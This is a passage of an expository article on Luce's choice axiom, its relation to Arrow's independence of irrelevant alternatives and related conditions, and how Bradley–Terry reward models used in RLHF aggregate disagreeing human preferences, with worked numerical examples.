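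Luce's predictions are hard to correct by a general rule because a close substitute takes choices from the option it resembles, but a similar option that is clearly inferior can make people choose the original more often. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) observe in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that the known departures from the axiom often conflict in direction and size, which makes it difficult to predict choices from many different menus.

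### Correlated noise

The simplest repair for Debreu's example is to let the noise in Thurstone's model be correlated. On a day when the commuter can't face a crowd, the utility of both buses falls together. Suppose all three options have the same average utility, the noise is normal with equal variances, and the car's noise is independent of the buses'. The car's share then depends on the correlation between the buses:

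| Correlation between the buses | Car's share of choices from all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 1 | 50% |

The same assumption explains why people distinguish sharply between near-copies, because the noise they share cancels out when they are compared. Bakshi and colleagues show that if unrelated options have uncorrelated noise, a noise correlation of ρ between two near-copies affects the choice between them as if the gap between them were multiplied by 1/√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore has the same effect as doubling the gap.

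To use this model, a researcher has to know the correlations. Thurstone assumed the same correlation for every pair because data on pairs cannot determine a separate one for each. A researcher who wants the correlations to differ must assume some other structure in advance or collect choices from larger menus.

### Nested logit

The *nested logit* supplies such a structure by sorting similar options into groups called nests. A number λ, greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how dissimilar the options in a nest are. If u(x) is the logarithm of Luce's weight for x, the nest N has the weight

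W(N) = ( Σ e^(u(y)/λ) )^λ,

where the sum is over the options in N that are on the menu. The probability of choosing x is then the product of two Luce formulas, one for the nest and one for the option within it:

P(x) = W(N) / (sum of the weights of all nests) × e^(u(x)/λ) / Σ e^(u(y)/λ).

If u is zero for the car and both buses, and the buses share a nest, the bus nest has a weight of 2^λ and the car has a weight of 1. With λ = 1, the car gets a third of the choices, as in Luce's model. Its share rises to 41 per cent with λ = 0.5 and 48 per cent with λ = 0.1, and approaches a half as λ approaches zero. When a menu contains just two options from the same nest, the log-odds are the difference in u divided by λ. An option chosen 62 per cent of the time with λ = 1 is therefore chosen 73 per cent of the time with λ = 0.5.

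The nested logit assumes the researcher can draw the nests correctly before seeing the choices. It also keeps constant odds within each nest, so the problem can recur in a nest of three buses if two are especially alike. Some options belong in more than one group. Gul and colleagues give the example of an airline that flies to two destinations and two rivals that each fly to one of them. A traveller who is equally likely to want either destination, and doesn't care about the airline, will choose the larger airline over either rival 3/4 of the time. When all three are available, the traveller will choose it half the time, whereas Luce's formula predicts 3/5.

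To handle such cases, Gul and colleagues propose the *attribute rule*. The traveller first chooses an attribute, here a destination, and then chooses among the options that have it. Each step has its own Luce-type formula. Options may share some attributes and not others. With rich enough data, the researcher can infer the attributes from the choices instead of having to specify them.

### Mixed logit

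In the *mixed logit*, the weights can vary between people or occasions, but each choice still follows Luce's formula for the weights that apply to it. The restaurant with two groups of diners is a small example. In larger applications, the researcher usually assumes that a taste, such as how much people mind an extra minute of travel, follows a normal or other continuous distribution, and estimates its mean and spread.

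A mixed logit is the natural fix when people's tastes differ. But Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, with enough freedom in the distribution of tastes, it can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the individuals obey Luce's axiom.

All of these repairs are random utility models, so they satisfy regularity and cannot produce the attraction effect. Steverson and colleagues describe a rule that can violate regularity. It divides every option's value by a factor that depends on the menu, then adds double exponential noise. If adding an unpopular third option halves the factor, odds of 3 to 2 between the first two become 9 to 4. The more popular option's share can rise from 60 to about 68 per cent, even if the new option takes 2 per cent. But the factor is the same for every option on a menu, so if one option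 is chosen more often than another on one menu, it is chosen more often on every menu that contains both. The rule therefore cannot reproduce the camera example, where the better camera overtakes the cheap one.

### Luce's defence

Luce reviewed the axiom's experimental failures in 1977 but did not abandon it. He wrote that perhaps its greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". If the axiom describes how a rational person would choose, violations in experiments may show only that people did not choose rationally.

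Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this view by showing that the axiom amounts to two requirements. First, the options that can be chosen must satisfy menu consistency, which means that if any options with a chance of being chosen from a larger menu remain on a smaller one, they are exactly the options with a chance there. Second, their probabilities on the smaller menu must equal their conditional probabilities on the larger menu, given that the choice falls within the smaller one.

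Debreu's commuter meets the first requirement and violates the second. On the full menu, the probability of taking the car, given that the commuter doesn't take the red bus, is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. When the red bus stops running, the probability of taking the car is 1/2. The commuter doesn't seem to be making a mistake. The probabilities differ because conditioning leaves out the days when the commuter took the red bus, but after the service is cancelled, the commuter takes the blue bus on those days. The second requirement is reasonable when people who lose their first choice switch to the other options in proportion to those options' popularity, but rational people need not do so.

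Luce's original motivation was more modest. He wrote in 1959 that a comparison of two alternatives "should be unaffected by the addition of alternatives" or by the removal of others, and admitted that the probabilistic version of this idea was "not perfectly clear". Lambrecht (2020), in *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models*, argues that constant odds do not capture this idea, because they concern only which option comes first. The commuter ranks the car above the blue bus on half of all days, whether or not the red bus is running, but adding the red bus changes the odds of choosing the car over the blue bus.

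### How many choices a test needs

Even if the axiom is false in general, it may be accurate enough for a particular purpose. Luce roughly estimated that testing this by comparing the odds between two options on a menu of two and a menu of three would take thousands of choices.

A standard approximation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the odds at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the options are about equally popular. If adding the third option changes the odds from 1 to 1.1, the researcher needs about 8,600 independent choices from each menu. If the odds change from 1 to 1.5, as in the restaurant, about 460 are enough. The required numbers rise steeply if one of the two options is unpopular.

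Larger sets of options make the axiom harder to test, because there are many more ways to violate it than to satisfy it. For example, the odds might be constant on every menu except one. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices needed to detect any sizeable violation, in the worst case, grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus under test. For all menus of two or more options, d is 5,110 with ten options and about 10.5 million with twenty, so doubling the number of options multiplies the minimum by about 45. For pairs alone, d rises from 90 to 380 and the minimum roughly doubles. These figures are lower limits, and Seshadri and Ugander do not provide a test that achieves them. They apply to an unrestricted search for violations, so someone who suspects a particular pair of near-copies can test that suspicion with far less data.

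The tests economists have used perform badly. McFadden, William Tye and Train proposed the first formal ones in 1977, and later researchers found them biased. Several replacements estimate the weights with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates differ. In simulations, Simon Cheng and Scott Long found that such tests often reject the axiom when it is true and often fail to reject it when it is false, even with very large samples. Many researchers still use Luce's model because it is easy to fit and interpret. Seshadri and Ugander point out that researchers naturally fall back on it when no test can confidently reject the axiom. Failing to reject the axiom in a small sample is weak evidence that the odds are constant.

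## Three different conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

In 1977 Luce called his choice axiom "a natural probabilistic formulation of K. J. Arrow's famed principle" of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether he was right depends on which condition he meant, because economists use that name for at least three, and Arrow worked with two of them.

| Condition | What changes | What stays fixed | What must not change |
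|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | People's preferences about other alternatives | The alternatives, and everyone's preference between x and y | The group's ranking of x and y |
| Menu consistency | The menu | The chooser's preferences | Which of the remaining options the chooser picks, if any earlier pick remains |
| Luce's choice axiom | The menu | The chooser's tendencies | The odds of choosing x over y |

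Arrow's independence applies only to a rule that combines the preferences of several people. The other two conditions apply to the choices of any person or committee, however those choices are made.

### Menu consistency, property alpha and the weak axiom

If a diner picks fish from a menu of fish, soup and salad, menu consistency requires the diner to pick fish again when the kitchen runs out of salad. To allow for ties, let C(A) be the set of options that the chooser would accept from menu A. If B is a smaller menu contained in A, and at least one option in C(A) is still available in B, then

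C(B) = C(A) ∩ B.

John Nash used a version of this condition in 1950 in his theory of bargaining, where two people have to agree on one outcome. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, recount his reasoning that if two rational people would agree on x when many outcomes are possible, they should find it easier to agree on x when some of the other outcomes are no longer available.

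Herman Chernoff published a weaker condition in 1954, which Sen later called *property alpha*. It requires an option chosen from the larger menu to remain acceptable on the smaller one, but it lets other options join it:

C(A) ∩ B ⊆ C(B).

Sen's rule that treats two alternatives as tied whenever people disagree about them satisfies alpha but violates menu consistency. For the two voters with the rankings CAB and BCA, the group can choose B or C from all three alternatives, but not A, because both voters prefer C to A. From A and B alone, it can choose either, because the voters disagree. B is still acceptable, as alpha requires. But menu consistency requires B to be the only choice, because the group accepted B and rejected A when all three were available.

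The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson introduced for consumers, states that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Menu consistency extends the axiom to choices with ties. Even without ties, the weak axiom can be stronger than alpha, because it also compares menus that overlap without one containing the other. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *'Regular' Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, explain that the weak axiom and alpha are equivalent if the chooser always takes exactly one option and we know the choice from every menu. If someone chose x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contained x and y, alpha would require the person to choose both x and y from the pair, which is impossible because the person takes only one option.

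The weak axiom and alpha are not equivalent for shoppers, because shoppers never face a menu of just two baskets. Dasgupta and Pattanaik describe a consumer like this one (the numbers are invented). He has £12 to spend. When apples cost £1 and oranges £2, he buys two apples and five oranges. When the prices are reversed, he buys five apples and two oranges. Each time, he could have bought the other basket for £9, so he violates the weak axiom. He does not violate alpha, because neither budget contains the other. Alpha places no restriction on any consumer who spends all his money and buys some of both goods, because any smaller budget contained in the old one would exclude the basket he chose.

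### What menu consistency has to do with rankings

Arrow proposed menu consistency in 1948 and again in a 1959 paper on individual choice. There he proved that if we know the choices from all finite menus, they are menu-consistent exactly when the chooser ranks the options, possibly with ties, and always takes the highest-ranked ones available. The main step is to show that choices from pairs are transitive.

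1. Suppose that x is acceptable from {x, y}, and y from {y, z}.
2. If z is acceptable from {x, y, z}, menu consistency makes y acceptable there too, since y is acceptable from {y, z}.
3. If y is acceptable from {x, y, z}, then by the same reasoning so is x.
4. Something must be acceptable from {x, y, z}, so x is. By menu consistency, x is also acceptable from {x, z}.

A group that ranks all the alternatives and chooses the highest-ranked one available is menu-consistent, however it arrived at the ranking. Menu consistency therefore corresponds to social ordering, rather than independence, among Arrow's five conditions.

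The proof needs menus of two and three options, which never occur in Nash's bargaining theory because any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Peters and Wakker construct a rule for three bargainers that satisfies Nash's condition and never picks an outcome when another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Its choices still reveal a preference for one outcome over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

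Sen argued in 1993 that sensible people can violate menu consistency because the menu can be informative. For example, a polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket, but leaves the last one. One can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options. This reply preserves the condition, but if every change of menu creates new options, no choice could violate it.

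### The candidate who dies after the vote

Arrow introduced his independence condition with an election in which a candidate dies after polling. He wrote that the choice from *S*, the set of surviving candidates, "should be independent of the preferences of individuals for candidates not in ...". The earlier election with 21 voters shows how much this sentence leaves open. Three voters rank the candidates ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. Suppose the group uses the Borda count, and D, who comes last, dies before anyone takes office.

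| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the original ballots | 24 | **44** | 38 | 20 |
| Points if the seven had ranked BCAD | 31 | 44 | **45** | 6 |
| Points after crossing out D and counting again | 16 | 23 | **24** | – |

The group could keep the original totals, which elect B. This method is menu-consistent, because the group always picks the highest available candidate from a single ranking. But it violates Arrow's independence, because the choice between B and C can depend on how voters ranked D, who is dead. If the seven voters who ranked BDCA had put D last instead, C would have won by one point, although nobody would have changed their ranking of A, B and C.

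Alternatively, the group could cross out D and count again, which elects C. The seven ballots then read BCA no matter where D was ranked, so opinions about D make no difference. But this method is not menu-consistent, because B wins when all four candidates are alive and loses when D dies, even though no voter ranked D first or changed their mind.

"D's death should not change the winner" and "opinions about D should not affect the choice among the survivors" are therefore different requirements, and on these ballots the Borda count can meet either one but not both. Recalculating the Borda count for each menu satisfies Arrow's own version of independence, which requires the choice from each menu to depend only on preferences over the options in it. Arrow's theorem does not rule out this method because its choices need not follow a social ordering. On menus of two, the method is the same as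 majority voting, so its choices between pairs can form a cycle.

### Did Arrow confuse two conditions?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the example doesn't illustrate Arrow's condition. When a candidate dies, people presumably keep their preferences, whereas Arrow's condition compares situations in which preferences differ. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his own condition for another one. In the same year, Paramesh Ray distinguished several notions of independence that other writers had often confused. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow against Hansson in 1991.

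Arrow's wording allows a more charitable reading, in which the death explains why the menu contains only the survivors. The comparison is then between two electorates that rank the survivors the same way but disagree about the dead candidate, and it seems right that both should elect the same person. On this reading, the example is about changed preferences after all, and it is an argument against keeping the original totals.

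Even so, the example supports less than the theorem requires. A group might ignore opinions about D once D is dead but use them while D is alive, perhaps as evidence of how strongly people prefer B to C, and counting again after D's death does this. To conclude that opinions about D are irrelevant while D is running, we must assume that the group ranks B and C the same way whether D is alive or dead. This assumption is menu consistency, so the example needs both conditions to reach Arrow's result.

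Maskin's convention of treating an absent candidate as if everybody ranked them last also closes the gap. D's death then counts as a change in preferences, and Arrow's independence prevents it from affecting how the others are ranked. The convention is harmless for the Borda count. If all 21 voters put D last, A has 37 points, B 44 and C 45, which gives the same order as a recount with D crossed out. For other rules the convention is a further assumption, which Arrow's framework cannot express because its set of alternatives is fixed.

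Writers on voting still often attribute the menu version to Arrow. Darlington (2017), for example, defines the condition as requiring that the winner stay the same when a losing candidate drops out and the votes are counted again, and traces it to Arrow's 1951 book. Voters have good reason to care about this condition, but Arrow's theorem is not directly about it. A simpler argument shows that it is hard to satisfy. Suppose a rule must select one winner from the rankings of Ann, Ben and Cal, and must follow the majority when only two candidates remain. If it selects A, then C wins once B drops out, and the same problem arises if it selects B or C.

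### Letting a random voter choose

Arrow's independence also differs from Luce's axiom. Suppose four commuters share one journey to work every day, and a random draw decides which of them chooses the transport:

| Commuter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | car, blue bus, red bus |
| 2 | car, red bus, blue bus |
| 3 | blue bus, red bus, car |
| 4 | red bus, blue bus, car |

When all three options are available, they take the car with probability 1/2 and each bus with probability 1/4. When the red bus isn't running, commuter 4 switches to the blue one, so they take either the car or the blue bus, each with probability 1/2. The odds of the car over the blue bus fall from 2:1 to 1:1, which violates Luce's axiom. But the probabilities on each menu depend only on how the commuters rank the options on that menu, so the procedure satisfies the probabilistic counterpart of Arrow's condition.

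A different lottery satisfies Luce's axiom but violates Arrow's condition. Suppose the group of 21 voters draws its winner at random, and each available candidate's chance is proportional to their original Borda total. The odds of B over C are 44 to 38 on every menu that contains both, so Luce's axiom holds. If the seven voters move D to last place, the odds become 44 to 45, although no voter has changed how they rank B against C.

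A group could also demand both conditions at once. Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, study procedures that turn each person's choice probabilities into choice probabilities for the group. There are at least three alternatives, and the procedure must work for all individual probabilities that satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity. They impose three requirements:

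- The group's probability of choosing x over y depends only on each person's probability of choosing x over y.
- If everyone chooses x over y with at least a certain probability, so does the group.
- The group's own probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity.

They prove that the group must then copy one particular person's choice probabilities, whatever the others' are. Letting a randomly drawn member choose amounts to averaging people's probabilities, which meets the first two requirements. It fails the third because the averaged odds may not be constant even when each person's are, as happened when the restaurant combined two groups of diners.

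The proof relies on people who are certain about some choices. If everyone gives every option some chance, the group can use the geometric mean of their odds. If Ann's odds of choosing x over y are 8 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 2, the group's are √(8 × 1/2), or 2 to 1. This gives each option the geometric mean of its Luce weights, so the group satisfies Luce's axiom as well as the other requirements, and nobody is a dictator. The method fails when Ann is certain to choose x and Ben is certain to choose y, because the product of their odds is undefined.

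### Luce's claim and the theorem behind it

Ray denied that Luce's condition was related to Arrow's. He wrote that it "falls in a different category altogether" because it concerns probabilistic choices. That reason is not enough, since Pattanaik and Barrett's first requirement also concerns probabilities and is recognisably Arrow's. A better reason is that Luce's axiom involves only one chooser and no profile. Pattanaik and Barrett trace Luce's axiom to the conditions of Chernoff and Nash, and call Arrow's "entirely different".

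Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved in 2021 that Luce's choice axiom is linked to menu consistency, the condition in Arrow's 1959 paper on individual choice. Let C(A) now be the set of options the chooser takes from A with positive probability.

**Theorem (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues).** Choice probabilities on all finite menus satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if

- C is menu-consistent, and
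- whenever B is contained in A, and x is an option in B with P(x, A) > 0, then P(x, B) = P(x, A) / P(B, A).

The second requirement is the rule for conditional probability, which Alfréd Rényi used as an axiom in the 1950s. If P(B, A) is positive, Luce's axiom implies both requirements. Under the axiom, P(x, A) = P(x, B) · P(B, A) for every x in B, so x has a positive probability on the smaller menu exactly when it has one on the larger menu. This is menu consistency. Dividing the equation by P(B, A) gives the rule for conditional probability.

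For the converse, if P(B, A) is zero, both sides of Luce's equation are zero. If P(B, A) is positive, the rule for conditional probability gives the equation for each x in B that has a positive probability of being chosen from A. Any other x in B also has zero probability of being chosen from B, by menu consistency, so both sides are zero.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that such a chooser, who follows a ranking and breaks ties by Luce's weights, is the limit of a random utility model as the noise disappears. Suppose a customer values coffee and tea at 1 and milk at 0, and chooses them with probabilities proportional to 3e^(1/λ) for coffee, 2e^(1/λ) for tea and 1 for milk, where λ measures the noise. With λ = 1, the customer takes milk about 7 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.2 about 0.1 per cent. As λ approaches zero, the probability of milk falls to zero, but the odds of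 coffee over tea stay at 3 to 2.

The theorem supports Luce's claim if "Arrow's famed principle" means menu consistency. For a person who always makes the same choice from the same menu, the two conditions are identical. But Luce mainly studied the case where every option has some chance of being chosen. C(A) is then all of A and C(B) is all of B, so C(B) = C(A) ∩ B always holds and menu consistency is trivial. The axiom's only substantive requirement in this case is its rule for conditional probability, which has no counterpart in Arrow's work on individual choice.

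Dasgupta and Pattanaik study another way to extend menu consistency to random choice. Under their probabilistic weak axiom, a change of menu may raise the probability of any group of remaining options by at most the total probability of the options removed. Removing the red bus frees a probability of 1/4, and the probability that Debreu's commuter takes the blue bus rises by exactly that much, so the commuter satisfies the axiom. If we know the choice probabilities on every menu, the axiom is equivalent to regularity. For people who always make the same choice from a given menu, it reduces to the ordinary weak axiom. A probabilistic version of Arrow's principle for individuals can therefore allow the blue bus to gain all of the red bus's probability, whereas Luce's axiom requires the car to gain a proportional share.

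## What a reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's axiom no matter how much the people who supplied the comparisons disagree. Whether its ranking of the answers satisfies Arrow's independence condition depends on how developers fit the scores.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take one request with a fixed set of answers, and suppose that developers collect the same number of comparisons for every pair. Let p(x, y) be the share of those comparisons that x wins against y, let r(x) be the score of x, and write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In the Bradley–Terry model, x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). The best-fitting scores make the observed results as probable as possible, so they maximise

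Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum is over all ordered pairs of different answers. The ranking follows in four steps.

1. Let d = r(x) − r(y). The pair x and y contributes p(x, y) log σ(d) + (1 − p(x, y)) log σ(−d) to the sum, and the derivative of this with respect to r(x) is p(x, y) − σ(d).
2. At the maximum, these derivatives add up to zero for each answer x, so

   Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

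   where both sums are over the other answers y. The left side is x's observed total of wins, and the right side is the total that the model predicts.
3. Add 1/2 to both sides, as if x also tied with itself. The right side is now F(r(x)), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum is over all the answers, including x.
4. F is the same function for every answer, and it increases with t. A higher total of wins therefore always means a higher score.

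If each person judges every pair, the total on the left is x's Borda count divided by the number of people, so the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the people correctly.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation in step 2 to Zermelo's work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech all found or restated it later, but they assumed the data followed the model. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the equation's link to the Borda count in 2009, in nearly the form above, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF.

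Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that the Bradley–Terry model is the only one in which each answer's total of wins contains everything in the data that matters for estimating the scores. Suppose the data contain a cycle in which k beats l, l beats m and m beats k. Reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged. If only the totals matter, both sets of results must be equally probable given the scores. Hamilton and colleagues show that this condition leads to the Bradley–Terry model. A fit of Thurstone's Case V therefore uses more than the totals.

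The derivation also assumes that finite best-fitting scores exist. As with chess ratings, this requires every group of answers to win at least once against the rest. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) credits this condition to Lester Ford's 1957 paper. If everyone agrees on the best answer, its score grows without limit. Developers can prevent this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. The penalty adds another term that increases with r(x) to the right side of the equation, so the ranking is still Borda's.

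### Changing one's mind about C

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers ABC and the other 40 per cent rank them BCA. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C with 60 per cent of the vote. B gets 40 per cent against A but wins every comparison with C. Now suppose the 60 per cent rank the answers ACB instead.

| | Total wins before | Score before | Total wins after | Score after |
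|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | −0.54 |
| C | 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4 | −1.24 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | −0.27 |

Only differences between scores matter, so A's score is set to zero. B leads before the change and comes last after it, although nobody has changed their view of A and B. This violates Arrow's independence condition. The model predicts that A will beat B 42 per cent of the time before the change and 63 per cent after it. The true figure is 60 per cent both times.

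Luce's axiom holds both before and after the change. Before the change, the scores imply that people choosing from all three answers would take A 38 per cent of the time, B 51 per cent and C 11 per cent. The odds of A over B are 0.74 to 1, whether or not C is available. After the change, they are 1.72 to 1, again with or without C.

Whether the first result is a mistake depends on what one wants from the ranking. B is nobody's last choice, but 40 per cent of people put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrower majority behind them, and mention the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. Maskin's argument about positions supports the reversal. Before the change, only the people who prefer B put C between A and B, which suggests that they felt more strongly than the others. After the change, everyone puts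 C there. The argument assumes that nothing distinguishes the alternatives in advance. Answers that an AI system generates independently for the same request fit this assumption better than most candidates for office do, at least before anyone has read the answers.

The 60 per cent could also have put A first by pretending to prefer C to B. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but an organised group that supplied feedback might have one.

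Training can magnify a small difference in scores. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of the usual procedure, in which the system produces answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)).

Here π₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training, and β sets how strongly the training favours answers with higher reward. If the three answers start out equally probable and β is 1, the system reproduces Luce's probabilities, giving A 38 per cent of the time and B 51 per cent. If β is 5, it gives B 82 per cent of the time and A 18 per cent, although most people prefer A.

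### Which pairs people compare

So far every pair has had equal weight. Suppose instead that developers pick the two answers for each comparison at random, and that some answers come up more often than others. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, which is an answer's chance of beating a rival drawn in the same way. (If the draw produces the same answer, it counts as a tie.)

In the first profile, when the rival is A or B, A's chance of winning is 0.1 higher than B's. When the rival is C, it is 0.4 lower. If C makes up a share c of the draws, A ranks above B when 0.1(1 − c) > 0.4c, or c < 1/5. With the same people holding the same opinions, a developer will therefore find that A is best if they are rarely shown C, and that B is best if they are often shown it. Adding near-identical copies of C has a similar effect to showing C more often.

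If developers choose pairs in some other way, the ranking can even contradict everyone. Suppose three people rank four answers ABCD, CDAB and DABC. All three prefer A to B. But they are never asked about that pair, only about these:

| Comparison | Votes | Fitted difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| B against C | B wins, 2 to 1 | log 2 |
| C against D | C wins, 2 to 1 | log 2 |
| D against A | D wins, 2 to 1 | log 2 |

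Adding the differences puts B above A by 3 log 2, or about 2.1, so the model predicts that B will beat A eight times out of nine. The model fits the data perfectly because the comparisons contain no cycle that could be inconsistent with it. If the other pairs had hundreds of comparisons each, a few direct comparisons of A and B would not change the order.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia had earlier used unequal numbers of comparisons to make a fitted ranking contradict the majorities. This can also happen with equal numbers of comparisons. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, the majorities agree on the ranking ABC, but the scores give BAC.

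### One label for each pair

The derivation treats p(x, y) as the share of a population, but developers often pay for only one opinion on each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, study this case. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of answers to a request, that different people may label different pairs, and that each answer has its own freely adjustable score. Under these assumptions, they prove that

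- if one answer wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest score, and
- if the labels fit a single ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

This is because each share is now 0 or 1, so an answer's total is the number of rivals it beats. An answer that beats all its rivals therefore has the highest total. It also has no finite best-fitting score, so one has to add a penalty or consider what happens as the scores grow.

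Xiao and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults. But the "majority" in their result is a single person. Suppose that a different person, drawn at random from the population in which 60 per cent rank the options ABC and 40 per cent BCA, labels each of the three pairs. A then wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, B wins both with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. A, the majority's favourite, is therefore less likely to come first than B. If one person labels all three pairs, the labels give that person's ranking and A comes first 60 per cent of the time, a procedure known as random dictatorship.

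OpenAI used something close to the second arrangement. In 2022 its researchers reported asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each request. But a reward model uses the same parameters to score answers to many thousands of requests. If it treats similar requests alike, it again pools different people's labels, and the result moves back towards the Borda count.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single label for the majority's choice. An answer's total is then the number of rivals it beats by a majority. Ranking answers by this total is called the *Copeland rule*. In the earlier election with 21 voters, an ordinary fit puts B first, but the Copeland rule puts the Condorcet winner, C, first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already use majority labels because they regard the minority's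 votes as noise.

Even with this repair, the ranking violates Arrow's independence condition. With Ann, Ben and Cal's original rankings, each answer beats one rival, so all three tie. If B's position changes as in the table that introduced Arrow's condition, B beats both rivals and C still beats A. C then ranks above A, although nobody has changed their view of those two.

Majority labels also remove information that a developer might want to keep. Xiao and colleagues propose a condition called *preference matching*. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first of two answers, the system should produce it 60 per cent of the time. With more answers, the odds between any two should match the votes on that pair, whenever all pairs can be matched at once. They prove that this is possible exactly when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, and that the ordinary fit then achieves it. With only majority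 labels, the data would be the same whether the first answer had 60 or 99 per cent support, and the best fit would have the system produce it every time.

### Scores that depend on features

If a reward model learned a separate score for each answer, it would be useless for answers that nobody has compared. Real reward models calculate scores from the text, using the same parameters for every answer, so changing one answer's score changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues showed that this can make the model contradict a unanimous preference even if every person has judged every pair. The Borda count never contradicts a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher total.

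They study the simplest case, in which the reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of numbers, called features, that describe the answer. They assume that each person also ranks answers by some weighted sum of these features, so the reward model could reproduce any one person's ranking exactly.

This invented example works in the same way as theirs. Each answer is scored on detail, from 0 to 2, and accuracy, out of 100. Seventy per cent of people want as much detail as possible, and 30 per cent want as little as possible. When two answers are equally detailed, both groups prefer the more accurate one. The first group ranks the answers ABCD, and the second ranks them CDBA.

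| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 | 2.1 | 1.08 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.61 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.003 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C to D, and C would finish far ahead if each answer's score could be fitted freely. But the best-fitting weights are 0.61 for each unit of detail and −0.0027 for each point of accuracy, so D ranks slightly above C. The model will apply the same weights to new answers. If two answers are equally detailed but one has no accuracy and the other has full marks, every person in the example would choose the accurate one, but the model predicts that people will choose it only 43 per cent of the time.

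The negative weight comes from the comparisons involving A. A has twice as much detail as B, but it beats C and D no more often than B does, because the same 70 per cent of people vote for it. A model that used only detail would therefore give A too large an advantage. Accuracy is the only other feature, so the fit lowers A's score by giving accuracy a negative weight. Only the comparison of C with D directly shows that people like accuracy, but those answers differ by one point, so getting that comparison wrong hardly affects the fit.

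Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. Developers usually fit a reward model by minimising a *loss*, a penalty that depends on how far the scores disagree with each comparison. With linear scores, any loss that can fall below its value at a tie can produce a ranking that contradicts everyone if the loss is either strictly convex, or convex and never falls as the disagreement grows.

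### Rules that protect unanimity

Training on majority labels solves only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues show that, with linear scores, it makes the fitted model reproduce the majority preferences whenever they form a ranking that some set of weights can produce. But any rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote will contradict a unanimous preference in some case. Such a rule treats unanimous and narrow votes alike, so when no set of weights can satisfy all the majorities, it may go against a unanimous one.

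Their alternative, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto*, chooses a ranking directly.

1. Count how many rivals each answer beats by a majority.
2. Keep only the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. There is always at least one, because each person's own ranking qualifies.
3. Among the answers that come first in at least one of these rankings, put the one with the most majority wins first.
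4. Fill second place in the same way, given the choice of first place, and continue to the end.

In the example with detail and accuracy, the rule ranks the answers ABCD. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule respects unanimity, and that it reproduces the majority preferences whenever some set of weights can. It also puts an answer first if more than half the people do, and never demotes the leading answer because someone has ranked it higher. If every ranking is possible, the rule is the same as Copeland's, so it still violates Arrow's independence condition.

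A computer can apply the rule by solving a series of small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of answers. The rule doesn't require complete rankings, but it does require the unanimous preferences and the direction of each majority, which a sparse sample of comparisons may not show. The guarantee covers only the answers in the data, because many different weights can produce the same ranking of those answers but may rank new ones differently. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and do not claim that the rule trains better chatbots. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that also works on partial preferences and on data with majority cycles. The algorithm produced fewer violations of unanimity and of majority preferences than an ordinary linear fit, but making it efficient for large sets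 of answers is still an open problem.

### More flexible models and better data

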